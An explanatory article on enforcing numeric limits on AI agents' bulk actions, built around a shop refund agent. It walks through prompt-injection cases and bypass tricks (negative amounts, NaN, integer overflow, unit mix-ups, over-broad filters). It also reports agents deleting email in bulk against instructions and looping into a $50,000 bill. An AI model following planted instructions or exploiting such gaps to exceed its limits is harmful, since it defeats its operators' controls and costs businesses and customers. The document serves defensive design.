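# Enforcing numeric limits on AI agents' bulk actions when the inputs may be hostile

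## What a numeric limit on an agent is and who can attack it

An AI agent is a program in which an AI model chooses which operations to run on other systems. Unlike a chatbot that only tells a customer how to get a refund, an agent can find the order and issue the refund. Companies often set a numeric limit on what an agent may refund, delete, send or buy, such as 200 orders or $5,000 a day. The limit has to hold both when the model makes a mistake and when someone deliberately tries to push the agent past it.

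The model inside an agent only produces text. To request an operation, it writes the operation's name and parameters in an agreed format, and the program around the model runs the operation and returns the result. Each such request is a tool call. A bulk action is a tool call, or a run of them, that affects many records, messages or payments. One call whose parameters select a thousand orders is a bulk action, and so are a thousand calls for one order each. A limit that catches only one of these forms is easy to get around by using the other.

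Prompt injection is text planted in material an agent reads in order to steer what the agent does. O'Reilly, the technology publisher, explains that it works because the operator's instructions, retrieved documents and tool outputs all reach the model as one stream of tokens (the word fragments a model reads and writes), with no hard boundary between instructions and data. In September 2025, researchers at the security company Noma disclosed such an attack on Agentforce, Salesforce's agent platform. An attacker could type instructions into the description field of an ordinary sales-enquiry form, and the text would be stored in the customer database. When an employee later asked the agent to process the enquiry, the agent followed the planted instructions along with the employee's and sent customer data to an outside server. The server's domain was on Salesforce's list of trusted destinations,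 but its registration had lapsed, and the researchers had bought it for about five dollars.

Nobody can promise that a model will resist every such text, so the limit has to sit outside the model. The enforcement point is the trusted program outside the model that allows or refuses each tool call before it runs. AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* argues for this placement on the grounds that a model can affect the outside world only through the program that runs its tool calls, so a check there covers everything the agent does through that program, whatever the reason. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, sells such a checkpoint, but the argument does not depend on the product. It does depend on the agent having no other route to its tools, since calls made that way would escape the check. O'Reilly's article adds that checking a limit at this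 point is easier than recognising a disguised instruction, because whether a payment exceeds a fixed sum has a definite answer, while an attacker can always invent another disguise.

### A shop's refund agent

For example, a shop's support agent reads customer email and can call `refund_orders(filter, amount_each)`. `filter` selects orders, such as all those that arrived late in March, and `amount_each` is the dollar amount the tool refunds on each one. The shop allows at most $100 per refund, 200 orders per 24 hours and $5,000 per team per 24 hours.

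The $100 limit is a per-call cap, which the enforcement point checks against one tool call alone by comparing `amount_each` with 100. The 200-order and $5,000 limits are cumulative. They apply to a count or a sum over many tool calls, here within a 24-hour window, so the enforcement point also needs a running total of what the agent has already done.

A single team's average refund determines which of the two cumulative limits it reaches first. At the full $100 per refund, the team reaches the $5,000 limit after 50 orders, well short of the 200-order limit. It reaches the order limit first only when refunds average less than $25.

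Suppose the agent makes a call that refunds 180 orders at $20 each. The total is $3,600, which is within all three limits. An hour later, the agent makes the same call for a different 180 orders. The second call would also be within the limits on its own, but together the two calls refund 360 orders and $7,200. This breaks both cumulative limits, even though each refund is only a fifth of the per-call cap.

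People who write limits can easily forget to cap the running total. O'Reilly's article illustrates the enforcement point with a purchasing agent that may approve invoices of up to $50,000 from approved vendors, but needs a human to sign off on anything above $10,000. When the agent proposes a $1.2 million invoice, the check correctly rejects it before any payment request goes out. But the sample rules contain no running total, so on their own they would let through 120 invoices of $10,000 each, totaling $1.2 million, without a human seeing any of them. The article lists rate limits among the things such rules should contain, but the sample omits them.

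### What the attacker controls

A threat model describes what an attacker can do and which parts of the system the defender relies on. The attacker of the refund agent writes text that the agent reads, which any customer with an email account can do. Since no one knows in advance which text will work on which model, it is sensible to assume that the attacker can choose any parameter the model fills in. For the shop, that includes the filter and the amount, as well as how many calls the agent makes and when.

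A customer could email about a broken kettle and end with a paragraph imitating a head office notice that says every order placed in March now qualifies for a $95 goodwill refund. If the model follows it, the agent calls `refund_orders` with a filter for March and an amount of 95. With 4,000 matching orders, that one call would pay out $380,000, though no single refund would exceed $100.

O'Reilly's article cites academic work in which one poisoned email got a model to leak secret login keys in up to 80% of trials. That is the top figure for one particular attack, not a general success rate, but the difference matters little to a defender who has to survive repeated attempts. Security testers at Mandiant, a Google company, have had similar success inside businesses. *One runaway AI agent racked up a $50,000 cloud bill* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes how they persuaded an internal assistant that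 it was taking part in an authorised security test and gave it an access token for an outside GitHub account they controlled. The assistant then copied sensitive code to that account. GitHub was an approved destination, and the assistant used only permissions it legitimately held. An attacker could likewise misuse the refund agent without exceeding its permissions, because its job is to refund orders.

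The shop trusts the enforcement point, the counter store (the database that holds the running totals) and the tool's own code, which finds the matching orders and pays the refunds. Trust here means only that the limit depends on them. A bug in the tool that refunds an order twice and reports it once would break the limit without any attacker. The attacker in this threat model cannot edit the tool's code, write to the counter store or log in as a member of staff. A limit on the agent does not stop someone who steals the shop's payment credentials, because that person does not need the agent.

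A single request can also mix trusted and untrusted data. AWS gives the example of a bulk discount rule based on the customer's tier and the order size. The tier comes from a signed login token that the model cannot alter, but the order size comes from the model's tool call, so an attacker may have chosen it. In the shop, the enforcement point can take the logged-in user's identity from a token, but it has to treat `filter` and `amount_each` as if the attacker had typed them. Those values therefore need their own constraints before they are used in any calculation.

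### Why a limit in the prompt does not bind

The easiest way to set a limit is to write it into the system prompt, the standing instructions that an operator puts ahead of everything else the model reads. An operator might write, "Never refund more than 200 orders a day." This instruction changes how likely the model is to produce different outputs, but no part of the system checks the number of refunds against 200. The model also receives the instruction in the same stream of text as the kettle email, so a paragraph planted in the email can compete with it directly.

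The request can fail even without an attacker. The ICAEW, a professional body for accountants, describes a February 2026 incident involving Summer Yue, an AI safety researcher at Meta. Yue had told an OpenClaw agent to confirm before acting and had tested it successfully on a dummy inbox. On the real inbox, it began deleting email in bulk, and Yue had to switch off the computer to stop it. Yue explained that the real inbox was too big and the agent had lost the original instruction. The instruction was clear, but it gave no protection when the volume of work was largest, which is the situation people write limits on bulk actions for.

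A further problem with putting a cumulative limit in a prompt is that a model working on one customer's email normally has no access to the refunds the same agent made in other conversations that day. Even a model that followed its instructions perfectly could not keep to a limit of 200 orders per 24 hours unless another system kept the total.

O'Reilly's article argues for checking each call with ordinary deterministic code, which gives the same answer for the same input. It rejects putting a second model in front of the tool to judge whether each call looks acceptable, because that model has the same weakness as the first. For a numeric limit this seems clearly right, since comparing two numbers takes no judgment. The prompt can still mention the limit, because a model that knows about it will propose fewer calls that the enforcement point has to refuse. The article also advises keeping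 the filters and training that make models harder to fool, but the limit should not depend on the prompt, the filters or the training.

### Overruns without an attacker

A shop that trusted all its customers would still need the limit. The best collection of evidence on this concerns what agents cost to run, mainly charges for calls to AI models, rather than money they pay out. Khan (2026), in *Token Budgets*, catalogued 63 confirmed incidents between 2023 and 2026 in which an agent overran its owner's budget. They come from public GitHub issue reports and cover 21 projects for building agents. Khan searched those projects' issue trackers for terms such as "budget", "infinite loop" and "runaway", looked at 167 candidates and kept 110. These were the 63 incidents, 28 cases where a project's maintainers acknowledged that a budget control was missing or broken, 14 requests for such a control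 and 5 borderline cases. The largest loss, reported by one user, was about $2,150.

A second person then labelled the entries without seeing Khan's labels. The two agreed on 101 of 113 ratings, or 89.4%. Cohen's kappa, the usual statistic for this, corrects for chance agreement: κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ), where pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected by chance. Here pₑ is about 35%, so κ is 0.837, which is high.

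That score does not support the number 63, though. The raters chose between four labels: a bug that the project fixed, a bug it left unfixed, a maintainer's own description of the problem, and a feature request. Khan later grouped the entries separately into 63 incidents, 28 gaps, 14 requests and 5 borderline cases. Eighty-two entries carry one of the two bug labels, so nobody can derive the 63 from the labels. Khan acknowledges this and describes the boundary between unfixed bugs and feature requests as the weakest part of the scheme.

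Nor can the catalogue show how common overruns are. Khan picked projects partly because they had budget options or budget complaints, and then searched them for budget complaints. Such a method finds failures by design and never counts the agents that ran without trouble. As a partial check Khan took 20 popular agent projects without using budget keywords to choose them, and found qualifying reports in 12. This makes it less likely that the pattern is an artefact of the search. But it is a share of projects with at least one report, from a single rater, and it gives no rate per agent or per month. What the catalogue does establish is that independent teams keep running into the same failure. (Khan also tests a remedy, which sets aside an estimated cost before each call runs.)

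The largest group in the catalogue, 27 of the 110 entries, consists of retry loops, in which an agent repeats a failing step and pays for each attempt. Two raters agreed only moderately on these groupings (κ = 0.44), so the count is rough. A much more expensive case from September 2026 shows the same mechanism, with no attacker involved. The case comes from Mandiant's *AI risk and resilience* (2026), a report by Google Cloud's security arm. Pogorelec also covered it, and Churchill (2026) retells it in detail in *One null value, 15,000 API calls, a $50,000 bill*. An unnamed global financial-services company had an agent that reconciled anomalies in its accounting ledger. When the agent met a corrupted empty value, the formatting tool it called failed, and the agent kept trying to force a correction. In under an hour it made more than 15,000 expensive calls to other services, ran up about $50,000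 in cloud charges and disrupted live business transactions.

The average call in that hour cost a little over $3, so any plausible per-call cap would have allowed them all. A cumulative limit of $5,000 on the same charges would have stopped the agent after roughly 1,500 calls, or about six minutes. A limit restrains only the quantity it counts, so the shop's limits on refunds and refunded dollars would not have stopped the ledger agent from spending on cloud services. Stopping the charges at $5,000 also would not have undone whatever the agent had already written to the billing databases, to which it had direct access.

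Churchill blames the missing ceiling and argues that a spending dashboard or an alert would have been no substitute, because the run ended before anyone could have read one. Cloud billing delays support this argument: on AWS, an operation appears in the activity log within minutes, but its cost doesn't appear in the billing data until a day later (InfoQ, 2026). An alert based on the activity log would come sooner, but at the ledger agent's rate of spending, even a ten-minute delay would have cost the company more than $8,000.

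## Writing the limit as an invariant

A limit written as "at most $5,000 a day" does not define a day, specify whether the agent may reach exactly $5,000, or explain how to treat a payment that is still in progress. A program needs all three answers before it can check a payment against the limit, and an attacker will exploit whichever answer is loosest.

### What to count

Calls are the easiest thing to count because every call passes the enforcement point. AWS's *Authoring temporal policies*, part of the manual for its enforcement product, has a rule that lets an agent call a money-transfer tool three times within five minutes and makes any further call in that time fail. This works when each call makes one transfer. The shop's `refund_orders` takes a filter instead, and a filter for every order since January might match 8,000 orders. Refunding them all at $20 each would total $160,000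 but add only one to the call count.

Counting orders stops that call, because 8,000 is far above 200. But an order count doesn't cap the money refunded, since 200 refunds can total $200 or $20,000. A dollar limit alone would allow 5,000 refunds of $1, which fit within $5,000 but leave 5,000 wrong entries in the shop's books. The shop therefore limits both. Similarly, an agent that sends email needs a count of recipients, because a single message can go to 10,000 people.

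### Which day, and up to where

The simplest window is the calendar day, with a total that resets at midnight. Under a $5,000 daily limit, an agent could refund $5,000 at 23:59 and another $5,000 at 00:01, sending out $10,000 in two minutes while staying within the limit on both days. The total in any 24 hours can't exceed twice the daily limit, because a 24-hour period overlaps at most two calendar days. A builder whose database only supports daily totals could therefore set the daily limit at $2,500, which guarantees at most $5,000 in any 24 hours but halves what the agent can refund on an ordinary day.

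A sliding window avoids that trade. At each call, the enforcement point adds up the charges from the preceding 24 hours, so at 00:01 it counts the $5,000 charged two minutes earlier and refuses the new charge. The counter store must keep every charge with its time, instead of the single number a calendar total needs, and someone who could alter the clock could empty the window. AWS's product uses sliding windows, and AWS's *Authoring Dogwood policies from natural language in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* warns that a rule meant to reset on a calendar boundary needs a different control.

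AWS's examples treat the boundary differently. One rule blocks transfers once their sum reaches 3,000 (`>=`), and another blocks them only when the sum exceeds $50,000 (`>`). When $100 refunds are issued one at a time against a $5,000 limit, the choice of operator determines whether the fiftieth is allowed. If a bulk tool refunds 50 orders at $100 each in one call, the total is exactly $5,000, so the operator determines whether all fifty customers get their money or none do. The shop's limit is "at most $5,000", so that call may run.

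### The invariant

Payments take time, so at any moment some money has left the shop and some is on its way. The limit has to cover both. Four quantities describe the position of one team:

- E is the real effect so far, the money that the agent's calls have paid out.
- S is the settled total, the sum of the final charges for calls that have finished.
- R is the sum of the outstanding reservations. A reservation is an amount that the enforcement point sets aside from the limit before an action runs and settles afterwards.
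- B is the limit, here $5,000.

The shop wants the following to be true at all times:

E ≤ S + R ≤ B

An invariant is a statement about a system that is true at the start and stays true after every permitted step. If this one is an invariant, E can never exceed B. Here is how the quantities move when the agent refunds 180 orders at $20, five of which staff had already refunded by hand:

| Step | E | S | R | S + R |
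|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | $0 | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Enforcement point reserves for 180 orders | $0 | $0 | $3,600 | $3,600 |
| Tool pays 175 orders and skips 5 | $3,500 | $0 | $3,600 | $3,600 |
| Enforcement point settles the call | $3,500 | $3,500 | $0 | $3,500 |

When the agent requests another 180 refunds an hour later, the enforcement point computes 3,500 + 3,600 = 7,100 and refuses. The order limit has its own E, S, R and B and follows the same rules. It would also block the request, since 175 + 180 = 355.

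### The proof

The first case is a limit that never resets. The inequality E ≤ S + R is too weak to prove by itself. If E already equals S + R while a call is still running, the inequality alone does not rule out the tool paying one more dollar. The proof therefore tracks each call and maintains two bounds. The finished calls have together paid out no more than S, and each unfinished call has so far paid out no more than its own reservation, r. Adding these up over all calls gives E ≤ S + R. Both bounds hold at the start because every quantity is zero.

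To make a reservation for a new call, the enforcement point calculates r, the most the call could pay out, and proceeds only if S + R + r ≤ B. It then adds r to R, so S + R is still at most B. The new call has paid out nothing yet, so it has not exceeded r.

During execution, the tool pays customers, but S and R do not change, so S + R ≤ B still holds. The amount paid under this call rises but never exceeds r, because r was the most the call could pay.

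A call settles when it finishes, having paid out some amount e. The enforcement point removes r from R and adds a final charge c to S, where e ≤ c ≤ r. The sum S + R changes by c − r, which is at most zero, so it stays within B. The total paid out by finished calls grows by e, and S grows by c, which is at least e.

A sliding window adds a step, the passing of time, which removes old charges from S. A charge might be removed while its payment is still inside the window. If the enforcement point dates each charge from its reservation, a call that reserves at 09:00 on Monday and pays at 15:00 would drop out of the total at 09:00 on Tuesday, only 18 hours after the payment. The enforcement point can prevent this by dating each charge from its settlement, which never comes before the payment, and by keeping open reservations in R however old they are. Each charge then stays in the window at least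 as long as its payment, so the limit holds for every 24-hour period.

Khan, whose method for preventing runaway model costs also reserves money before each call, proves a similar result. In any reachable state, the sum of actual costs is at most the sum of reservations, which is at most the starting budget. An operator can also choose never to credit back the unused part of a reservation, which means always setting c = r. Khan notes that the bound then needs one fewer assumption but is looser. In the example above, the shop would have $1,400 left for the day instead of $1,500.

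### What the proof takes for granted

Charges must never be negative, because a negative charge would pass any check and make room for more spending. This happened in version 0.0.3 of the agent framework that *Concordat* (2026) describes, where handing part of a budget to another agent could increase the first agent's allowance.

Each charge must be an upper bound on its effect. Khan has to estimate, because the price of a model call isn't known until the model has finished writing. The reservation is based mostly on the length of the text, multiplied by a safety margin. The shop knows the amount of each refund beforehand, but it still has to fix the list of orders when it reserves. If the tool runs the filter again at payment time and ten more orders match, the call pays out $3,800 against a reservation of $3,600.

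Every effect must pass the check. If the agent can also issue refunds through the payment company's web page, that money counts toward E but not toward S or R.

The proof also assumes that "compare S + R + r with B, then add r" is one indivisible step, which parallel calls can break, and that numbers do not overflow, which Khan states as a separate condition. Settling must wait until the call can have no further effect, which is awkward when a payment request times out and nobody knows whether it went through. *Agent libOS* (2026) describes an agent runtime with a sensible rule for this. The runtime releases a reservation only if the operation is known never to have started. If the outcome is unclear and there is no better measurement, it settles at the maximum.

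### Why the invariant includes the real effect

The invariant needs E because a limit on the recorded total alone, S + R ≤ B, allows a loss of any size. The enforcement point could guarantee that simpler limit on its own, since it writes both S and R, but what it writes can be wrong. Suppose a developer charges each call at `amount_each` and forgets to multiply by the number of orders. The call for 8,000 orders at $20 is then recorded as $20 against a limit of $5,000, and the shop loses $160,000.

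E ≤ S + R, the half of the invariant that relates the recorded totals to actual effects, depends on the tool's code as much as on the enforcement point. *Agent libOS* acknowledges this gap in its own accounting. Its budgets count calls and tokens in the runtime, and the paper states that these counts do not represent the provider's bill or the money spent. If accounting fails after an operation has taken effect, the runtime cannot undo the effect, so it keeps the reservation open for later recovery. This is the right choice because an open reservation can only make the total too high.

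### Why the check needs a memory

S and R both record past activity, so a check that looks only at the current request cannot enforce the invariant. Such a check gives identical requests identical answers, whatever its rule, so a shop that allowed one call for $3,600 would also have to allow a hundredth identical call.

*Agent Control Protocol* (Fernandez, 2026) describes a protocol that assigns each request a risk score and raises the score when an agent keeps repeating the same kind of request. Fernandez sent ten identical transfer requests from one agent to three checkers: the protocol with its history, the same protocol without it, and Open Policy Agent (OPA), a general-purpose policy engine that judges each request by itself. All three had allowed a single request with no history behind it. When sent the ten requests, the protocol with history approved two, escalated the third and refused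 the other seven. Both checkers without history approved all ten.

Fernandez describes this as a constructed comparison, not a statistical benchmark, and the result does follow from the designs. The more useful finding is that OPA refused correctly at the threshold when Fernandez gave it a count of the agent's earlier requests. So a stateless policy engine can help enforce a cumulative limit, provided something else keeps the count. In this set-up the program calling OPA kept it, and nothing guaranteed that the check and the update of the count happened together. A builder who already uses OPA can keep it, but a trusted component must hold the total and check and update it in one step. The protocol's own history would not enforce the shop's $5,000 limit either, because it counts requests, not dollars.

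### Stating the limit in a policy language

A shop could write all this in ordinary code or in a policy language, where the rule is a short text that an auditor can read without reading the surrounding program. AWS released one such language, Dogwood, in August 2026. It extends Cedar, an older AWS language whose rules can use only the current request, by adding conditions on what the agent has already done. InfoQ's *AWS Open-Sources Dogwood, Extending Cedar to Govern Sequences of Agent Tool Calls* (2026) explains that the interpreter evaluates these conditions from a log of past events and adds the result to the request as an extra field, and Cedar then decides as usual. This resembles OPA with a supplied count, except that Dogwood's policy engine records the history itself.

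Dogwood has operators that count events in a window, count distinct values and add up a field. AWS's manual uses the sum in a rule that limits transfers. For each new request, the engine adds up the `amount` fields of all transfer requests from the past five minutes, including the new one, and refuses the request if the total is 3,000 or more. With transfers of 1,000, it allows the first two and refuses the third, which would bring the total to exactly 3,000. In the invariant's terms, the engine computes S + R + r and requires it to stay strictly below the threshold. The shop would write `> 5000` in place of `>= 3000`.

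The rule adds up requested transfers, so each one counts from the moment the agent requests it. Adding up only completed transfers would leave out R. The engine never corrects the amount afterwards, so a transfer that fails halfway still counts in full until it leaves the window.

AWS's documents conflict on whether a refused request counts. The manual describes a request event as one the engine records "for each authorized request", which suggests that refusals do not count. The article on writing policies from natural language says that every attempt counts, including denied ones. The invariant holds either way, but the shop should test which is true. If refused attempts count, a single customer email that leads the agent to request $380,000 in refunds would use up the day's limit, and the agent could not pay any more refunds until the next day.

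Fitting the rule to `refund_orders` takes more than changing the number. Dogwood sums an input field of the call, and the call's only fields are `filter` and `amount_each`. Summing `amount_each` would repeat the developer's mistake described above, so trusted code has to find the matching orders first and put their count and total cost into the request. A tool that accepts free text would be even harder to limit. *Tether* (2026), which presents a rival policy engine, notes that Dogwood's history conditions cannot extract a file name from a shell command. They cannot extract an amount either.

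AWS's *Temporal policies* sets the longest window at 24 hours, which is just long enough for the shop's limits but rules out a weekly one. The total also covers only one session, and the caller can start a new one, so the rule above does not yet enforce a limit per team. When someone adds or changes a history-based policy, AWS ends the open sessions and the next ones start with an empty history, so tightening the limit at noon would give the agent a fresh allowance for the afternoon. A shop that keeps its own totals should carry S and R over when B changes. If the new B is below S + R, the invariant is false, and the enforcement point should refuse everything until enough old charges expire.

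### Which rules an enforcer can keep

Dogwood's operators are shorthand for formulas in a part of metric first-order temporal logic. "Temporal" means that the logic has operators such as "once in the past" and "since". "Metric" means that these can carry time bounds, and "first-order" that a formula can use variables for values such as accounts or orders. With time in days, a shop could write

always, for every order o: refund(o) → not once[1,30] refund(o)

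which forbids refunding an order that already had a refund between 1 and 30 days earlier.

A program cannot enforce every rule that can be written down. *Real-time Policy Enforcement with Metric First-Order Temporal Logic*, by Hublet, Basin and Krstić, distinguishes between events an enforcer can suppress, events it can cause, and events it can only observe. In the paper's example, an enforcer that can close a building's doors and keep them closed can enforce a rule about when they open. It would immediately detect any breach of a rule that nobody ever knocks, but it could not enforce that rule.

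The same distinction applies to the shop if staff also issue refunds by hand. A program that only sees staff refunds in a report cannot enforce the rule "All refunds together never exceed $5,000 a day." It can enforce "The agent issues no refund that would bring the day's total above $5,000, staff refunds included," because only a refund by the agent can breach that rule, and the enforcement point can refuse it.

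Hublet and colleagues generalize this to rules of the form "always φ", where the truth of φ depends only on the past and present. They prove that no algorithm can decide in every case whether such a rule is enforceable. But they also prove that every enforceable rule of this form has an equivalent in a guarded form, in which any violation involves either an action that the enforcer can suppress or the absence of one that it can cause. A builder can therefore do without such an algorithm by writing the rule in guarded form from the start. For refunds, the guarded rule is that a refund request never occurs together with a total above the limit.

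Their logic has no sum or count operator, so the theorem does not directly cover AWS's 3,000 rule. The same reasoning still applies, because refusing the current request always removes the violation. The theory also treats every action as instantaneous, which is a larger gap because a refund takes time between approval and payment. The reservations in R cover that time. The team's enforcer, EnfPoly, is fast enough, averaging less than 0.1 milliseconds per event in tests with random rules and event histories. *LEANGUARD* (2026), which uses a similar language of time-bounded rules about the past, goes further on correctness with a machine-checked proof that its evaluator agrees with the logic.

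Every rule that is enforceable in this sense is a safety rule, meaning that any breach can be shown from a finite stretch of history. "Every customer with a valid claim eventually gets a refund" is not a safety rule, because the refund could always still come later. A numeric limit can stop the agent from paying too much, but it cannot ensure that the agent pays what the shop owes.

### Caps inside caps

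Circle, the company behind the digital dollar USDC, builds a different kind of limit into its wallets for agents. An owner who sets a transfer limit has to give four caps, and they must satisfy

per-transaction ≤ daily ≤ weekly ≤ monthly

The ordering rules out caps that could never take effect, such as a daily cap above the weekly one. If the owner sets both a general limit and one for a particular blockchain, the lower figure applies for each cap. If the owner sets no limits, the wallet is capped at 100 USDC a month.

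Each of the three longer caps is a separate invariant with its own window and B, and a transfer has to satisfy them all. The shop has no limit over more than a day, so an attacker who finds a trick that keeps working could take $5,000 a day, or $150,000 in a month, without exceeding a limit. A monthly cap of $20,000 would stop that after four days. It would also leave the agent unable to pay legitimate refunds for the rest of the month, so someone has to be ready to step in.

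Circle's handling of token approvals tests the invariant, because an approval lets another party withdraw up to a stated amount from the wallet later. Circle counts the full amount against the cap when the agent submits the approval, and this is an upper bound on what can leave. But the withdrawal may come on a different day from the approval. Under a daily cap of $1,000, an agent could approve $1,000 for a different party on each of five days, and all five could withdraw on the fifth. $5,000 would then leave in one day, although the counted daily total never exceeded $1,000. The weekly cap would still count all $5,000 if the five approvals fell within the same week. Circle also warns that its policies do not revoke existing approvals, and that the other party can use these outside Circle, where no check applies. An owner who adds a limit to a wallet already in use should therefore cancel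 the old approvals first, or withdrawals under them will add to E without having been counted in S or R.

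## Constraining the values that enter the count

The invariant holds only if r, the amount reserved for a call, is at least as much as the call can pay out. For `refund_orders`, r is the number of matching orders times `amount_each`. An attacker whose email steers the model can influence both factors, and one bad value can make r too small or even lower the running total.

### Negative amounts

Suppose a team's agent has refunded $4,900 of its $5,000 daily limit. It then calls `refund_orders` with a filter that matches 50 orders and an `amount_each` of -20. The $100 cap on `amount_each` allows this because -20 is less than 100. The charge is 50 × -20 = -$1,000, so the enforcement point computes a new total of $3,900 and accepts the call. The payment company rejects the negative refunds, so no money moves, but the recorded total stays at $3,900. The agent can then refund another $1,100, bringing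 the amount actually paid out to $6,000.

A larger negative number does more damage. A charge of -$1,000,000 would effectively remove the $5,000 limit, leaving only the limits of 200 orders and $100 per refund, which together would cap the day's payout at $20,000.

Correcting the total when a call fails only partly closes this gap. R includes the -$1,000 until the payment company answers, and the agent can spend the extra $1,000 in the meantime. If the answer never arrives, settling at the full reservation makes the -$1,000 permanent, even though that is the cautious choice for a positive charge.

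AWS's sample rules for money transfers don't protect against this. The transfer tool's `amount` is a required integer, but the 3,000 rule described earlier sets no lower bound on it, and neither does a similar rule that permits transfers only while their 24-hour sum stays below 60,000. After two transfers of 1,000, a request for -2,000 would bring the sum back to zero unless something else refused it. The tool behind the rule might refuse it, but AWS's manual doesn't specify whether it does. AWS's *Schema constraints*, which explains how a tool's parameters reach the policy, lists only types. An integer parameter becomes a `Long`, Cedar's 64-bit whole number, which can be negative. These are short teaching samples, but anyone who copies one should add a lower bound.

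The enforcement point should refuse any amount below one cent before it does any arithmetic. Dropping the minus sign from a negative amount would be worse, because the check and the tool would then use different numbers. If a customer returns a mistaken refund and the shop wants to restore the allowance, staff can do so through an operation the agent cannot call.

*Concordat*, the framework with the negative-budget bug described earlier, now requires every budget amount to be finite as well as non-negative. This excludes infinity and NaN ("not a number"), which are both valid floating-point values. Every greater-than or less-than comparison with NaN is false, so a check written as "refuse if the total is above 5,000" lets NaN through. The running total then stays NaN, and the check never refuses anything again. Python's standard JSON reader accepts NaN by default, so NaN can arrive in an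 ordinary tool call. Counting in whole cents with an integer type rules out NaN.

### Products that overflow

Most programs store a whole number in a fixed number of bits. The largest value that fits in a signed 64-bit integer is 9,223,372,036,854,775,807, or about 9.2 × 10¹⁸. In Java and some other languages, a product above that limit wraps around without an error and can come out negative.

Suppose the enforcement point multiplies before it checks the $100 cap, and the agent requests refunds on three orders at 2⁶² cents each. The true product is 3 × 2⁶², which is too large, so the program stores a number that is 2⁶⁴ lower:

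3 × 2⁶² − 2⁶⁴ = −2⁶²

Multiplying two positive parameters has produced an enormous negative charge, so checking each parameter for a minus sign would not have caught it. If the program adds the charge to the running total before anything rejects the call, the shop has the same problem as it did with the -$1,000 refund.

Khan's budget library avoids wrapping by using a subtraction that reports failure when the result doesn't fit. An even simpler remedy for the shop is to bound each factor before multiplying. With at most 200 orders of at most 10,000 cents each, the product cannot exceed 2,000,000 cents. Adding it to a running total of at most 500,000 cents gives at most 2,500,000, which fits easily in 32 bits.

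### Cents and dollars

In the shop's tool, `amount_each` is in dollars, but many payment companies take amounts in cents. If the developer of the enforcement point assumed cents, a call for 180 orders at 20 each would add 3,600 cents, or $36, to the recorded total while the tool paid out $3,600. The $100 cap would also let through single refunds of $10,000. Fifty of those would pay out $500,000 by the time the recorded total reached $5,000.

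The opposite mistake, reading cents as dollars, would stop the agent after $50 of refunds. Customers would complain, and the shop would find the bug the same day. The more dangerous mistake, reading dollars as cents, causes no complaints, so it can go unnoticed until an attacker or an accountant finds it.

In the refund example in AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies*, the stated requirement is a refund of "$500 or less", but the rule compares `context.input.amount` with 500, without a unit. The rule also uses `<`, so it refuses a refund of exactly $500, which the requirement allows. A separate AWS code sample declares a refund tool's `amount` as a plain integer, also without a unit. If a developer later changed such a tool from cents to dollars, the rule would still be valid, but its limit would be a hundred times higher.

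Trusted code should convert the amount to whole cents once, reject any amount that isn't a whole number of cents, and pass the converted value to both the check and the payment call. A name such as `amount_cents` makes a mix-up easier to spot in review. Decimal dollars also limit what a Cedar rule can do, because AWS turns a parameter of type `number` into a Cedar decimal, which Cedar can compare but not add or multiply. A rule could enforce the $100 cap but could not calculate the total cost of 180 refunds.

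A shop that sells in several currencies has to take each refund's currency from the order record. If the agent could choose it, an attacker could get a 100-dollar refund counted as 100 yen. The enforcement point should convert each amount into the limit's currency at a rate from a trusted source, and round up.

### Filters that match too much

Suppose the shop's developers add a parameter called `expected_orders`, so that the enforcement point can calculate the charge without querying the order database. The agent calls the tool with a filter for all orders since January, an amount of $20 and an `expected_orders` of 10. The enforcement point reserves $200. The tool then runs the filter, finds 8,000 orders and pays out $160,000.

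The model may have copied the 10 from a planted instruction or guessed wrong. Filters often match more than they appear to. An empty filter or a wildcard may select everything, and a condition such as "status is not cancelled" selects almost every order the shop has taken.

The enforcement point should therefore ignore the declared number and have trusted code run the filter before the check:

1. The code looks up the distinct orders that match and stops if it reaches 201, since that already breaks the limit.
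2. The enforcement point calculates the charge from the length of this list and reserves it.
3. The code saves the list under a reference number, and the tool pays the orders on the list, once, without running the filter again.

Counting distinct orders prevents a common database mistake, in which a query that joins orders to their items returns each order once per item. A tool that processes the result row by row would refund a three-item order three times.

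The last step matters because orders can start to match the filter between the check and the payment. In *Mind the Gap*, Lilienthal and Hong (2025) studied this kind of flaw, where something changes after an agent checks it but before the agent uses it. They wrote a benchmark of 66 tasks and tried three remedies: rewriting the prompt, monitoring the checked data for changes, and fusing tools so that less can happen between the check and the use. With all three, the share of executed runs containing the flaw fell only from 12% to 8%. A saved list removes the flaw from the order count because the tool never looks up the matching orders again.

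*VirtualSet* (Zhang, 2026) makes the fixed list part of the permission. The system runs a query once and issues a single-use approval for exactly the objects the query returned. A later call can act on all or some of those objects but cannot add others. The system can also check that each object still satisfies the query when the action begins. The shop should do the same, so that an order drops out if staff have refunded it in the meantime. Dropping orders only lowers the payout, so r remains an upper bound.

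A fixed list sets how many orders the agent may refund, but the reasons for refunding them can still change. Zhang tested 40 scenarios in which a change to the data or its structure left the query's results identical. The system blocked 18 of the original approvals because the evidence behind them had changed. A numeric limit would have treated all 40 the same way because the count never changed.

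The program can give the agent a signed list, or keep the list and give the agent only a reference to it. Zhang built both. The reference is better for the shop because the model then has no list to shorten, alter or lose. The list must also include everything a refund triggers, such as the other orders in a bundle if refunding one automatically refunds the rest.

### Numbers that trusted code can work out

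The `expected_orders` parameter is one case of a wider mistake, which is to let a number the caller supplied determine how much a call counts toward the limit. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) call a similar arrangement "self-attestation" in *Beyond Approved Actions*. Their system, EffectMatch, compares the changes an operation makes to a database with the changes the application approved beforehand. If the agent could supply the approved changes itself, a match would not show that the application had approved them.

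In one example, a customer asks to cancel the unshipped part of an order. The request names only the order and the scope of the cancellation. Business rules then select the items that have not shipped and calculate the refund from the order's records. The researchers tested EffectMatch on twelve business tasks whose correct outcomes they had specified by hand, independently of the agent. It accepted every clean run and rejected the wrong result in all 39 combinations of a task and an injected fault, each repeated three times. This is good evidence that the comparison works once a trusted figure exists, but a business would have to write its own specifications.

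The shop's records also show what each customer paid, and no refund should exceed that amount. This limit would prevent the kettle email from triggering a $95 refund on a $30 order. Likewise, a purchasing agent's enforcement point should take prices from the supplier's catalogue, and an email agent's enforcement point should expand group addresses before counting recipients.

A preview count is no longer trustworthy once it has passed through the model, even if trusted code produced it. For example, a preview tool might return a count of 10 matching orders, which the model could change before passing it to the refund tool. The enforcement point should store the preview's result and look it up by reference.

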